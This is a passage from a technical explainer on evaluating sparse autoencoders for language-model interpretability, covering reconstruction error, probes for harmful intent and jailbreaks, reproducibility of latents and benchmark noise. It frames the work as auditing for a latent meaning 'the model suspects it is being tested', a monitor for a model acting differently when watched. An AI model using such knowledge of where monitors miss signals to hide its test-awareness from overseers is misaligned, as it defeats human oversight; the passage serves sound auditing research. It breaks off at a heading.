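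Average loss can hide rare failures. If an SAE drops a signal that matters on one token in 10,000, and this raises the loss on that token by 5 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats. An auditor interested in refusals should therefore splice the SAE into the network and compare refusals on the same prompts. The total number of refusals can also mislead, since the original and spliced networks might each refuse 800 of 1,000 requests even if 100 requests change from refusal to compliance and another 100 change the other way.

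*SAEBench* calls the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs, but whether it is necessary depends on the claim being tested. If splicing in the SAE's reconstruction changes the behaviour being studied, experiments inside the spliced network are a poor guide to the original. Experiments that keep the reconstruction error in place avoid this problem.

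## Finding out what the reconstruction error contains

Keeping the reconstruction error in place prevents it from distorting an experiment, but doesn't show what the error contains. An auditor who finds no latent representing suspicion of being tested needs to know whether the error could contain that representation. The error might be noise that the network ignores, features that a larger dictionary would learn, or structure that no sum of a few fixed directions can express.

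The reconstruction error cannot be strictly random, because an SAE always gives the same reconstruction for the same activation. Engels and colleagues therefore used linear regressions to test how much of the error they could predict from the activation.

### Predicting the error from the activation

They studied 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. All came from after the 200th token of a text, because earlier tokens are easier to reconstruct. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 activations and scored them on the rest using R², the share of the target's variance that a regression explains. With x for the activation and e for the reconstruction error, the measurements were:

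- Size of the error: ‖e‖² ≈ a · x. A list of weights, a, predicts the squared length of the error on each token.
- Error vector: e ≈ Bx. A matrix, B, predicts every number in the error. The predicted part, Bx, is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error.
- Nonlinear FVU: the share of the activations' variance that remains unexplained after adding Bx to the reconstruction.
- Errors across SAE sizes: ‖e_large‖² ≈ c‖e_small‖². A single constant, c, predicts a larger SAE's error on each token from a smaller SAE's error.

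In the paper's headline figures, the activation predicts over 90 percent of the variation in the error's size and about half of the error vector. But the full results range from 70 to 95 percent for the size, with the lowest values in the first and last few layers, and from 15 to 72 percent for the vector. Larger SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

The error of the small SAE from earlier, for example, is entirely linear. The SAE loses the third number of every activation in the table, so multiplying each activation by a matrix that keeps the third number and sets the other two to zero gives all four errors exactly.

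Nonlinear error can come from a latent's threshold. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1, and the feature it tracks has a strength of 0.5 on one token and 3 on another. The SAE reconstructs these strengths as 0 and 3, leaving errors of 0.5 and 0. The error is nonlinear because no single multiplier turns strengths of 0.5 and 3 into errors of 0.5 and 0.

Some SAEs also produce reconstructions that are systematically shorter than the original activations, by about 10 percent in Gemma Scope. If the regression had only corrected this shrinkage, the predicted error would have pointed in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5, so the regression found other structure too.

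The error's predictable size also hints that it contains features. Suppose two perpendicular features are either absent or present with strengths 3 and 2. The possible vectors include (3, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 0), with squared lengths 9, 4 and 13. The dot product of each vector with (3, 2, 0) equals its squared length. Engels and colleagues prove that such a predicting vector exists for any set of perpendicular features that switch on and off independently at fixed strengths, and argue that the result holds approximately for nearly perpendicular ones. In their tests, the size of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict than that of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

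New SAEs trained on the linear and nonlinear parts of one SAE's error explained about 46 percent and 41 percent of the variance, respectively. The latents from the linear part were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences are modest, and explaining 41 percent of the variance in the nonlinear part means the SAE found a good deal of structure there.

The nonlinear error also affects the network's performance. When Engels and colleagues added one part of the error back to the reconstruction before splicing it into the network, the network's loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part, whichever part they added.

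### What a larger dictionary would remove

To interpret these results, Engels and colleagues divide the error into three parts:

error = missing features + dense part + introduced error

Missing features have a direction that a larger dictionary could learn. The dense part is anything in the network's activations that is not a sparse sum of directions, such as Gaussian noise. Introduced error consists of the SAE's mistakes about features it has learned, such as a wrong direction or strength. The regressions don't separate these parts directly, but changes with dictionary size give some indication, because only the error from missing features should shrink as the dictionary grows.

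At a middle layer of each Gemma model, the nonlinear FVU was roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity. For example, if a small SAE has an FVU of 30 percent and the regression predicts half of its error, the nonlinear FVU is about 15 percent. If a larger SAE has an FVU of 20 percent and the regression predicts a quarter of its error, the nonlinear FVU is still about 15 percent, so the larger dictionary has removed only linear error.

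Engels and colleagues extended this pattern to larger SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents per token. They modelled the nonlinear error as constant and fitted a power law plus a constant to the total error. The fitted total levelled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain even in a very large dictionary. On this account, the error floor consists of nonlinear error, which they attribute mostly to introduced error, and a dense, linearly predictable part.

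The extrapolation is much less certain than the measurements. At the four other Gemma layers examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though few SAEs were available there. It also fell when more latents were active, so any floor is specific to a given sparsity. The Llama SAEs came in only two sizes per layer, too few to establish a trend.

Attributing each part of the floor to a cause is also uncertain. Engels and colleagues checked their method on artificial activations made of known SAE latents, adding noise to imitate the dense part and the introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the amounts of noise added at 0.98 and 0.90. But when they built activations from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise.

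The evidence for missing features is stronger. O'Neill and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60 percent of them. They also repeated the error regressions on their medical SAEs. The medical SAEs left less linear error than general-purpose SAEs of the same size, and more of their remaining error was nonlinear. Some of the general-purpose SAEs' linear error on medical text therefore consisted of features that an SAE could learn without a larger dictionary.

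### Curved features and dense signals

A curved feature could produce nonlinear error. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly around a circle, as a representation of the days of the week might be, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. If the latents are evenly spaced, the SAE approximates each point using the direction of the nearest latent.

| Latents on the circle | FVU | Share of the error that is nonlinear |
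|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 82% |
| 8 | 5% | 95% |
| 24 | 0.6% | 99% |

Most of the error an SAE makes on a curved feature is nonlinear, like the part of the error that Engels and colleagues found stays constant as SAEs get larger. But the error on a curved feature shrinks as the SAE adds latents for it, so such a feature can explain the constant part only if larger SAEs stop adding latents for it.

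If they keep adding them, they may neglect other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, an SAE with N latents finds a number of features proportional to

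N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation with a single, very common curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The reconstruction error can therefore keep falling while a rare feature, such as suspicion of being tested, is still missing from the dictionary.

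Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured α or β for a language model's true features. When they trained SAEs on artificial curved features that also varied in strength, extra latents soon stopped helping. If real features resemble these, curvature may not stop larger SAEs from finding rare ones.

Dense signals are a better candidate for the linear part of the floor. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They removed the directions of these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on the result, which learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the network and are not just a side effect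 of training.

Some of these latents track the token's position in a sentence or paragraph, and others relate to how uncertain the network is about the next token. This information is relevant at almost every token, so it would be useful for the network to represent it all the time. An SAE often uses two latents with opposite directions for one such signal, because a latent's value cannot be negative. With only 60 active latents per token, it cannot represent many signals that are always present and still have enough latents for everything else. Any signals it leaves out would appear as linear error, however large the dictionary became. This is an inference, because Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied the dense signals that SAEs had learned, not those they had missed.

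Dorrell gives a theoretical reason why a feature might stay in the error. If the feature varies widely enough while each latent is inactive, small changes to the existing latents may not reduce the training loss. A feature can therefore stay in the error even if it is important to the network.

### Probing the activation, the reconstruction and the error

An auditor who cares about one concept can test for it in the reconstruction error without classifying the whole error. The auditor trains the same kind of linear probe separately on the activations, the reconstructions and the reconstruction errors from the same labelled prompts, then compares the three AUROCs on held-out prompts.

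| Activation | Reconstruction | Error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The SAE kept the signal |
| High | Low | High | The SAE left the signal out |
| High | High | High | Both parts contain the signal |
| High | Low | Low | The signal is readable only when the parts are added together |

In the small example, a concept stored in the third number would give the second pattern. A probe on the reconstruction would do no better than chance, while a probe on the error would be perfectly accurate.

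A probe can reach a high AUROC on the error even when the reconstruction has lost none of the signal. Suppose an SAE returned 90 percent of every activation, leaving the other 10 percent as error. Probes on the activation, the reconstruction and the error would all do equally well, because scaling every activation by the same factor does not change the ranking of the prompts. The main measure of loss is therefore the drop in AUROC from activation to reconstruction, and the probe on the error helps to show whether the lost signal is there.

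The fourth pattern can occur when the SAE adds unrelated variation. Suppose the signal is s, the reconstruction contains s/2 + n and the error contains s/2 − n. If n varies a lot, it hides the signal in both parts, but adding them cancels n.

For a fair comparison, the three sets of vectors need to be on the same scale, because the errors are shorter and standard probe training penalises the larger weights that shorter vectors require. The probes also need to be tested on new kinds of prompt. Otherwise, a probe can rely on a cue that happens to accompany the concept in the training data, which can hide a loss of information about the concept itself.

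### Google DeepMind's results on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the first two of these probes, but not the one on the error. They wanted to detect users' harmful intent from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20. The training data had 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and included jailbreaks absent from the training data and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous prompt.

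The probe on the original activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on test prompts like those in training and about 0.999 on the new kinds of prompts. The table shows how much lower the AUROC was with the reconstruction.

| SAE | Training prompts | Similar test prompts | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

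On the new prompts, the probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one about 1 time in 20, compared with about 1 time in 1,000 for the original activations. A test on familiar prompts would have shown almost none of this difference.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. That is the simplest explanation, but the probe's training may account for part of the gap. Many directions can separate the training prompts almost perfectly, and training on the reconstruction may have found one that generalises badly when a better one was available. Training a probe on some of the new prompts' reconstructions and testing it on the rest would distinguish these explanations. If its AUROC reached 0.999, the information would still be in the reconstruction.

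A probe on the best single latent could not fit even the training prompts. Probes that combined about 20 latents could, but they generalised less well to the new prompts than the probe on the original activations. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

Smith and colleagues consider several explanations for these results besides lost information. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or its latents may represent misleading cues as clearly as the real signal. The comparison also understates what the SAE contributed. The team had learned from its latents that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting cues before training the probes, which probably helped the probe on the original activations too.

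### Why a probe on a few latents can fail

A probe on selected latents can fail even when the reconstruction is perfect, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains for a linear autoencoder. Suppose one latent is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and a second latent is 1 or −1 at random. The first latent alone has an AUROC of 1. Rotating both decoder directions by 45 degrees, and the latent values to match, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. But each new value mixes the concept signal with the random one, so the AUROC of either latent alone is 0.875, although a probe on both still works perfectly.

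In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe on the full activation predicted errors in the estimated direction of particles with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the paper's tests for this concept. This result alone doesn't show whether the information is missing from the reconstruction or spread over many latents.

The largest comparison has the same limitation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes for 113 classification tasks, mostly on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five kinds of probe trained on the original activations.

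To imitate a choice made in practice, they selected the method that did best on validation data for each task and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test AUROC. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. The main results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B.

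The results depended on how the probes were built. SAE probes generally did better with more latents and with SAEs that had more active latents per token, as one would expect if concepts are spread over several latents. When SAE and baseline probes both used only the last token, SAE probes won 2.2 percent of comparisons. Letting SAE probes use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6 percent, but it fell to 8.7 percent once the baselines could also use the whole text.

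Kantamneni and colleagues traced one failure to a single latent. The latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. The reconstruction might still contain the concept through other latents, but Kantamneni and colleagues did not train probes on it to check.

One latent, which seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, outperformed the usual probes. Its output conflicted with many labels in a standard grammar dataset, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25 percent of the labels were wrong. On those examples, the latent matched the corrected labels better than a classifier trained on the original activations, which had partly learned the labeling errors.

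Better reconstruction does not reliably make individual latents more useful. Across eight types of SAE released between 2023 and 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in probing. A post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks researchers care about.

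## Comparing the dictionary with other dictionaries and random ones

Training an SAE starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. The loss has many low points, so different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries that fit the activations about equally well. To judge a claim about a single latent, we need to know how many of the other dictionaries contain that latent and whether a partly random dictionary would have supported the same claim.

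Suppose one training run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and either one rebuilds the activation (3, 3, 3) exactly when its three latents each have a value of 3. But the highest cosine similarity between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is 0.67, so no latents match at the usual threshold of 0.7.

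### How many latents two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired latents between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent its own partner and maximizes the average cosine similarity across pairs. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

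Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their latents. Two with about 33,000 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more on Pythia, making nine in total. On average, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched latents have convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. A good label is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same latent.

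In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each. On average, a latent of one SAE had a match in about 75 percent of the others. Their dictionaries were smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose, who found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only decoder directions. The table shows how the result depends on the type of SAE. "Almost every run" means at least 95 percent of the other runs, and "almost no run" means at most 5 percent.

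| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Latents found in almost every run | Latents found in almost no run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

With longer training, the share of TopK latents found in almost no run fell, but it levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. Delisle and Tan found that in some networks, part of the disagreement between runs comes from latents that reconstruct a dominant direction.

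Benchmark scores can stabilize with much less training data than the latents need. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Training on 5 million tokens was enough to come close to the reference on reconstruction and several benchmarks, but only 2 percent of the resulting latents met Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a shared latent. At 50 million tokens, 29 percent did.

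A looser criterion, which requires the encoder and decoder pairings to agree but sets no minimum similarity, gave 67 percent at 5 million tokens. This figure may overstate what the SAEs learned from the data, because in two of the paper's three example pairs, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights.

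### Subspaces that recur when latents do not

Gerasimov and colleagues asked whether the unmatched latents were noise or different descriptions of the same part of the activation space, as in the example with three directions. They took the latents that appeared in very few runs and calculated the subspace that best captured their directions. The subspace from one run captured the corresponding latents of another run nearly as well as those of the run it came from.

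The effect also appeared in artificial data. Each activation was the sum of eight features out of 100, in a space of 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different starting weights recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but a latent for the plane had about a 25 percent chance of reappearing in another run.

This shows that crowding can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real SAEs. The recurring region in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the dimensions available. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60 percent of any direction's squared length, so the claim that such a region recurs is much weaker than the claim that a particular plane does.

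The unstable latents matter less to the average reconstruction. Hiding some of the stable latents harmed it more than hiding four times as many unstable ones. But unstable latents are also active less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and a low average effect is weak evidence that a rare latent is unimportant when it is active.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

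Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit is made of smaller ones). The differences between runs count against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to add latents from a larger SAE to it. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, adding a latent usually reduced the reconstruction error if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 without a close match in an SAE with 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 22 percent higher than on other inputs, while the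 larger SAE's was 13 percent higher.

One way to test whether an SAE's latents can be broken into smaller parts is to train a second SAE on their directions. When this was done for an SAE with 49,152 latents, the second SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Sparsity encourages an SAE to learn such combined latents because fewer of them need to be active at once. For example, an SAE can describe three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square, or with nine latents, one for each pairing of colour and shape, only one of which is active.

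The second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so these parts leave much of the Einstein latent unexplained. The network might also have an Einstein feature of its own, and the decomposition shows that the dictionary is not enough to determine whether it does.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that stable units exist. They assume that every activation is exactly a sparse sum of directions from one dictionary, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that no other dictionary can then describe the activations with fewer active features, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many on some inputs. They also prove that SAEs with suitable sparsity should recover the most common features first and keep them as the SAEs grow.

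One study tested whether different SAEs find the same directions, using two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions, while principal components calculated from those collections shared at most 15 percent.

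These results are compatible with the low overlap in Llama 3 8B. A dictionary with 4,096 latents has room mainly for common features, while most latents in a dictionary with 131,000 represent rarer ones. The results therefore support claims about common features more than claims about rare ones. The theorem does not show that real networks satisfy its assumption, and an SAE that leaves 15 percent of the variance unexplained cannot confirm that they do.

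### Too few active latents

All the SAEs in a comparison can agree and still be wrong, because training to reduce reconstruction error can favor the same wrong latent in each. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each has strength 1 when present, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. When both features are present, the activation is (1, 1). A dictionary with the correct directions reconstructs only one of them, with a squared error of 1, while a latent halfway between the two reconstructs both exactly. When only the second feature is present, the correct latent has no error, and the halfway latent returns (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.5. If the second feature appears alone half the time and with the first half the time, the average error is 0.5 for the correct latent and 0.25 for the halfway latent.

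Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this behaviour in artificial data with known features. In one test, two of five features were present on average, and an SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct dictionary, but training it with an L0 of 1.8 moved it away from that dictionary. Latents absorbed part of any feature that tended to occur with their own, and a negative amount of any feature that tended not to.

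In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, a trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. Choosing the SAE with the lowest error at a given sparsity would therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

When L0 is too low, the loss rewards latents that mix features, so SAEs trained from different starting weights can converge on the same incorrect latents. Raising L0 stops the loss from rewarding these mixtures, but it also made fewer latents reproducible in the TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues. Agreement between runs is therefore a poor guide to choosing L0.

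Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a different guide. Most latents should be unrelated to any given activation, so the activation's dot product with their directions should be close to zero. These dot products are larger when latents mix features. Researchers can train SAEs at several L0s, rank the dot products for each SAE, and compare a value near the middle of each ranking. In the larger test, this value was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes on a few latents also worked best at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

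A very high L0 also produces mixed latents, and there may be no single right value. In Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

### Tests with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. They made artificial activations by giving 3,200 features random directions in a 100-dimensional space and adding up about 20 at a time. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the number of features and roughly how many were active at once.

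When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 percent of them, which shows that the features could be found. The other three types, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none while explaining about 67 percent of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent in BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens instead of the number for each token.

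In a more realistic version, the most common features could be about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four types then explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

The features in these tests occurred independently, unlike those in language. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. In GPT-2, however, TopK was among the less reproducible types, so these results don't make it the safe choice for real networks.

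Theoretical results agree. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues derive conditions under which an SAE recovers the true features. They find that unless these features are extremely sparse, the SAE generally fails to recover them, and some shrink or vanish. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* adds that even a correct dictionary and a perfect reconstruction do not guarantee the right latent values. In the small SAE described earlier, for example, two sets of latent values gave the same reconstruction.

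### SAEs with random parts

For a real network, nobody can count the recovered features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared trained SAEs with three baselines that training could only partly change:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- Frozen encoder: the directions that determine when each latent fires stay random, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
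- Soft-frozen decoder: the latents' directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They trained all of these on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. They scored interpretability by how well a language model's labels for 200 latents predicted which texts activated them. For probing, they tested how well the best single latent classified texts by topic, language and similar properties. For editing, they changed latents to make the network place Paris in Japan, for example, and checked whether its other answers about Paris stayed the same.

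In the paper's main comparison, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing, and 0.73 on editing, while trained SAEs score 0.90, 0.72, and 0.72. The baseline scores combine the best results of different baselines. The table shows each baseline separately for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
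|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but not on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across the layers and SAE types in the main tables, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

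The editing score averages two parts, whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen decoder for Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The fact that the baselines nearly match the fully trained SAEs on editing is therefore informative only at layer 12 of Gemma.

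### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 random starting directions lying within the permitted range of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The soft-frozen decoder therefore almost certainly has no latent that closely matches a given feature. But its directions can contain a lot of learned information, and the encoder can learn freely. A decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature, compared with a typical value of 0.02 for a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

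A tighter limit makes this explanation less plausible. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, the learned component has a length of at most 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. The frozen decoder, whose directions stay fixed during training, scored higher on probing than both of these probing results.

The results show that good labels or good performance on probing and editing are not enough to conclude, as people often do, that an SAE has found the network's features. They don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing more than the baselines, and Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of the benchmarks, not a judgment of SAEs.

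The baselines should fail a test of reproducibility across runs. If two soft-frozen latents from different runs move as far as they can towards the same feature, their similarity is still only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because their random parts are nearly perpendicular. This is well below the threshold of 0.7, so latents that recur across runs of ordinary SAEs must have learned more than this baseline allows. Nobody has yet reported this comparison for the same network and SAE type.

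### SAEs for untrained networks

Another baseline randomises the network instead of the SAE. An untrained network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the words in the text, so an SAE can find latents that respond to particular words. Heap, Lawson and colleagues showed in 2025 that such latents can receive plausible labels.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and again found high label scores. These scores did not distinguish the random network from the trained GPT-2, but reproducibility did. The share of latents that recurred across runs collapsed for the random network, while it remained large for the trained one over a wide range of matching thresholds.

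Comparison with an untrained network is especially relevant to latents for surface properties. If an SAE for an untrained network also has a latent that separates tests from ordinary requests, the latent probably responds to wording or format, and its existence is not evidence about whether the trained network recognises tests.

### Noise in the benchmarks

Small gaps between an SAE and a baseline can be due to chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the *SAEBench* tests five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the benchmark's random seed. Two single runs of a test have to differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of its five scores before the difference is reliable at the 95 percent level.

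| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Label accuracy | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Removing a spurious correlation, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Damaging one probe but not others, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, the 0.03 probing gap that Korznikov and colleagues found could be noise in a single run of the five-dataset test, while the 0.03 interpretability gap is probably real. This is only a rough guide, because the thresholds come from a different SAE and the probing scores are averages over three seeds.

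A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. When Chanin let the last two tests in the table use 500 latents, SAEs scored lower the longer they trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. He recommends against using either test. He could not check label accuracy or editing against known features, because artificial activations come without text or a network to edit.

Chanin also trained four similar variants of an SAE from three starting seeds each. On several tests, a different variant scored best for each seed. Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants beyond chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A ranking of similar SAEs based on one training run each is therefore unreliable.

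### A procedure for testing a latent

An auditor who wants to rely on a latent, such as one labelled "the model suspects it is being tested", can check it as follows.

1. Train several more SAEs with the same settings, different starting weights and different samples of text. Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues kept the data fixed, so their figures leave out variation from the text. Public SAEs may not be suitable, because the whole Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, according to information that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave Paulo and Belrose. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one GPU.
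2. Train others with a smaller and a larger dictionary, and with several L0s. Use the dot-product check to find L0s that are clearly too low.
3. Match latents by direction and by activation. For each latent, report how many of the other SAEs have one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and how many have one whose values on the same texts have a correlation of at least 0.7. The two can differ. In one of the models that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg studied, 73 percent of latents persisted by direction but only 60 percent by activation.
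4. If the latent has no match, look for a small group. Calculate how much of the latent's squared length lies in the space spanned by, say, the five most similar latents of another SAE. Compare this with the best five directions from a random dictionary of the same size, since picking the best of many raises the figure by itself.
5. Repeat the test behind the claim on the three frozen baselines and on an SAE for an untrained copy of the network. Use several seeds and compare each gap with the noise in that test.
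6. Restate the claim at the level that survives.

Training a few more SAEs gives only a rough estimate of how often a latent reappears. If a latent reappears in all five of five other SAEs, its true chance of reappearing could still be as low as 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it reappears in 20 out of 20, the lower limit is 86 percent.

| What recurs in other dictionaries | Claim that survives |
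|---|---|
| A matching latent in nearly every run and size | SAEs of this kind learn a latent that responds to tests |
| A small group of latents | These latents together respond to tests |
| Only the subspace | Activations in this subspace differ between tests and ordinary use |
| Nothing | One SAE has a latent that responds to tests |

The first three claims also require the latent, group or subspace to outperform the baselines. Even then, the first claim is about SAEs rather than the network, because a low L0 can make every run learn the same mixture of features.

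An auditor should search all the dictionaries before claiming that a feature is absent, since any one of them may lack a latent that another has. A latent found in only one run can still be useful, because a researcher can test its effect in the original network.

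## Checking labels and causal effects in the original network

A latent that recurs in every training run can still have the wrong label, or have no effect on the behaviour it is supposed to explain even if the label is right. Researchers can check the label by running new texts through the original network to see when the latent fires. They can check the effect by changing the latent's contribution to the network's activation and seeing how the output changes.

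### How stable label scores are

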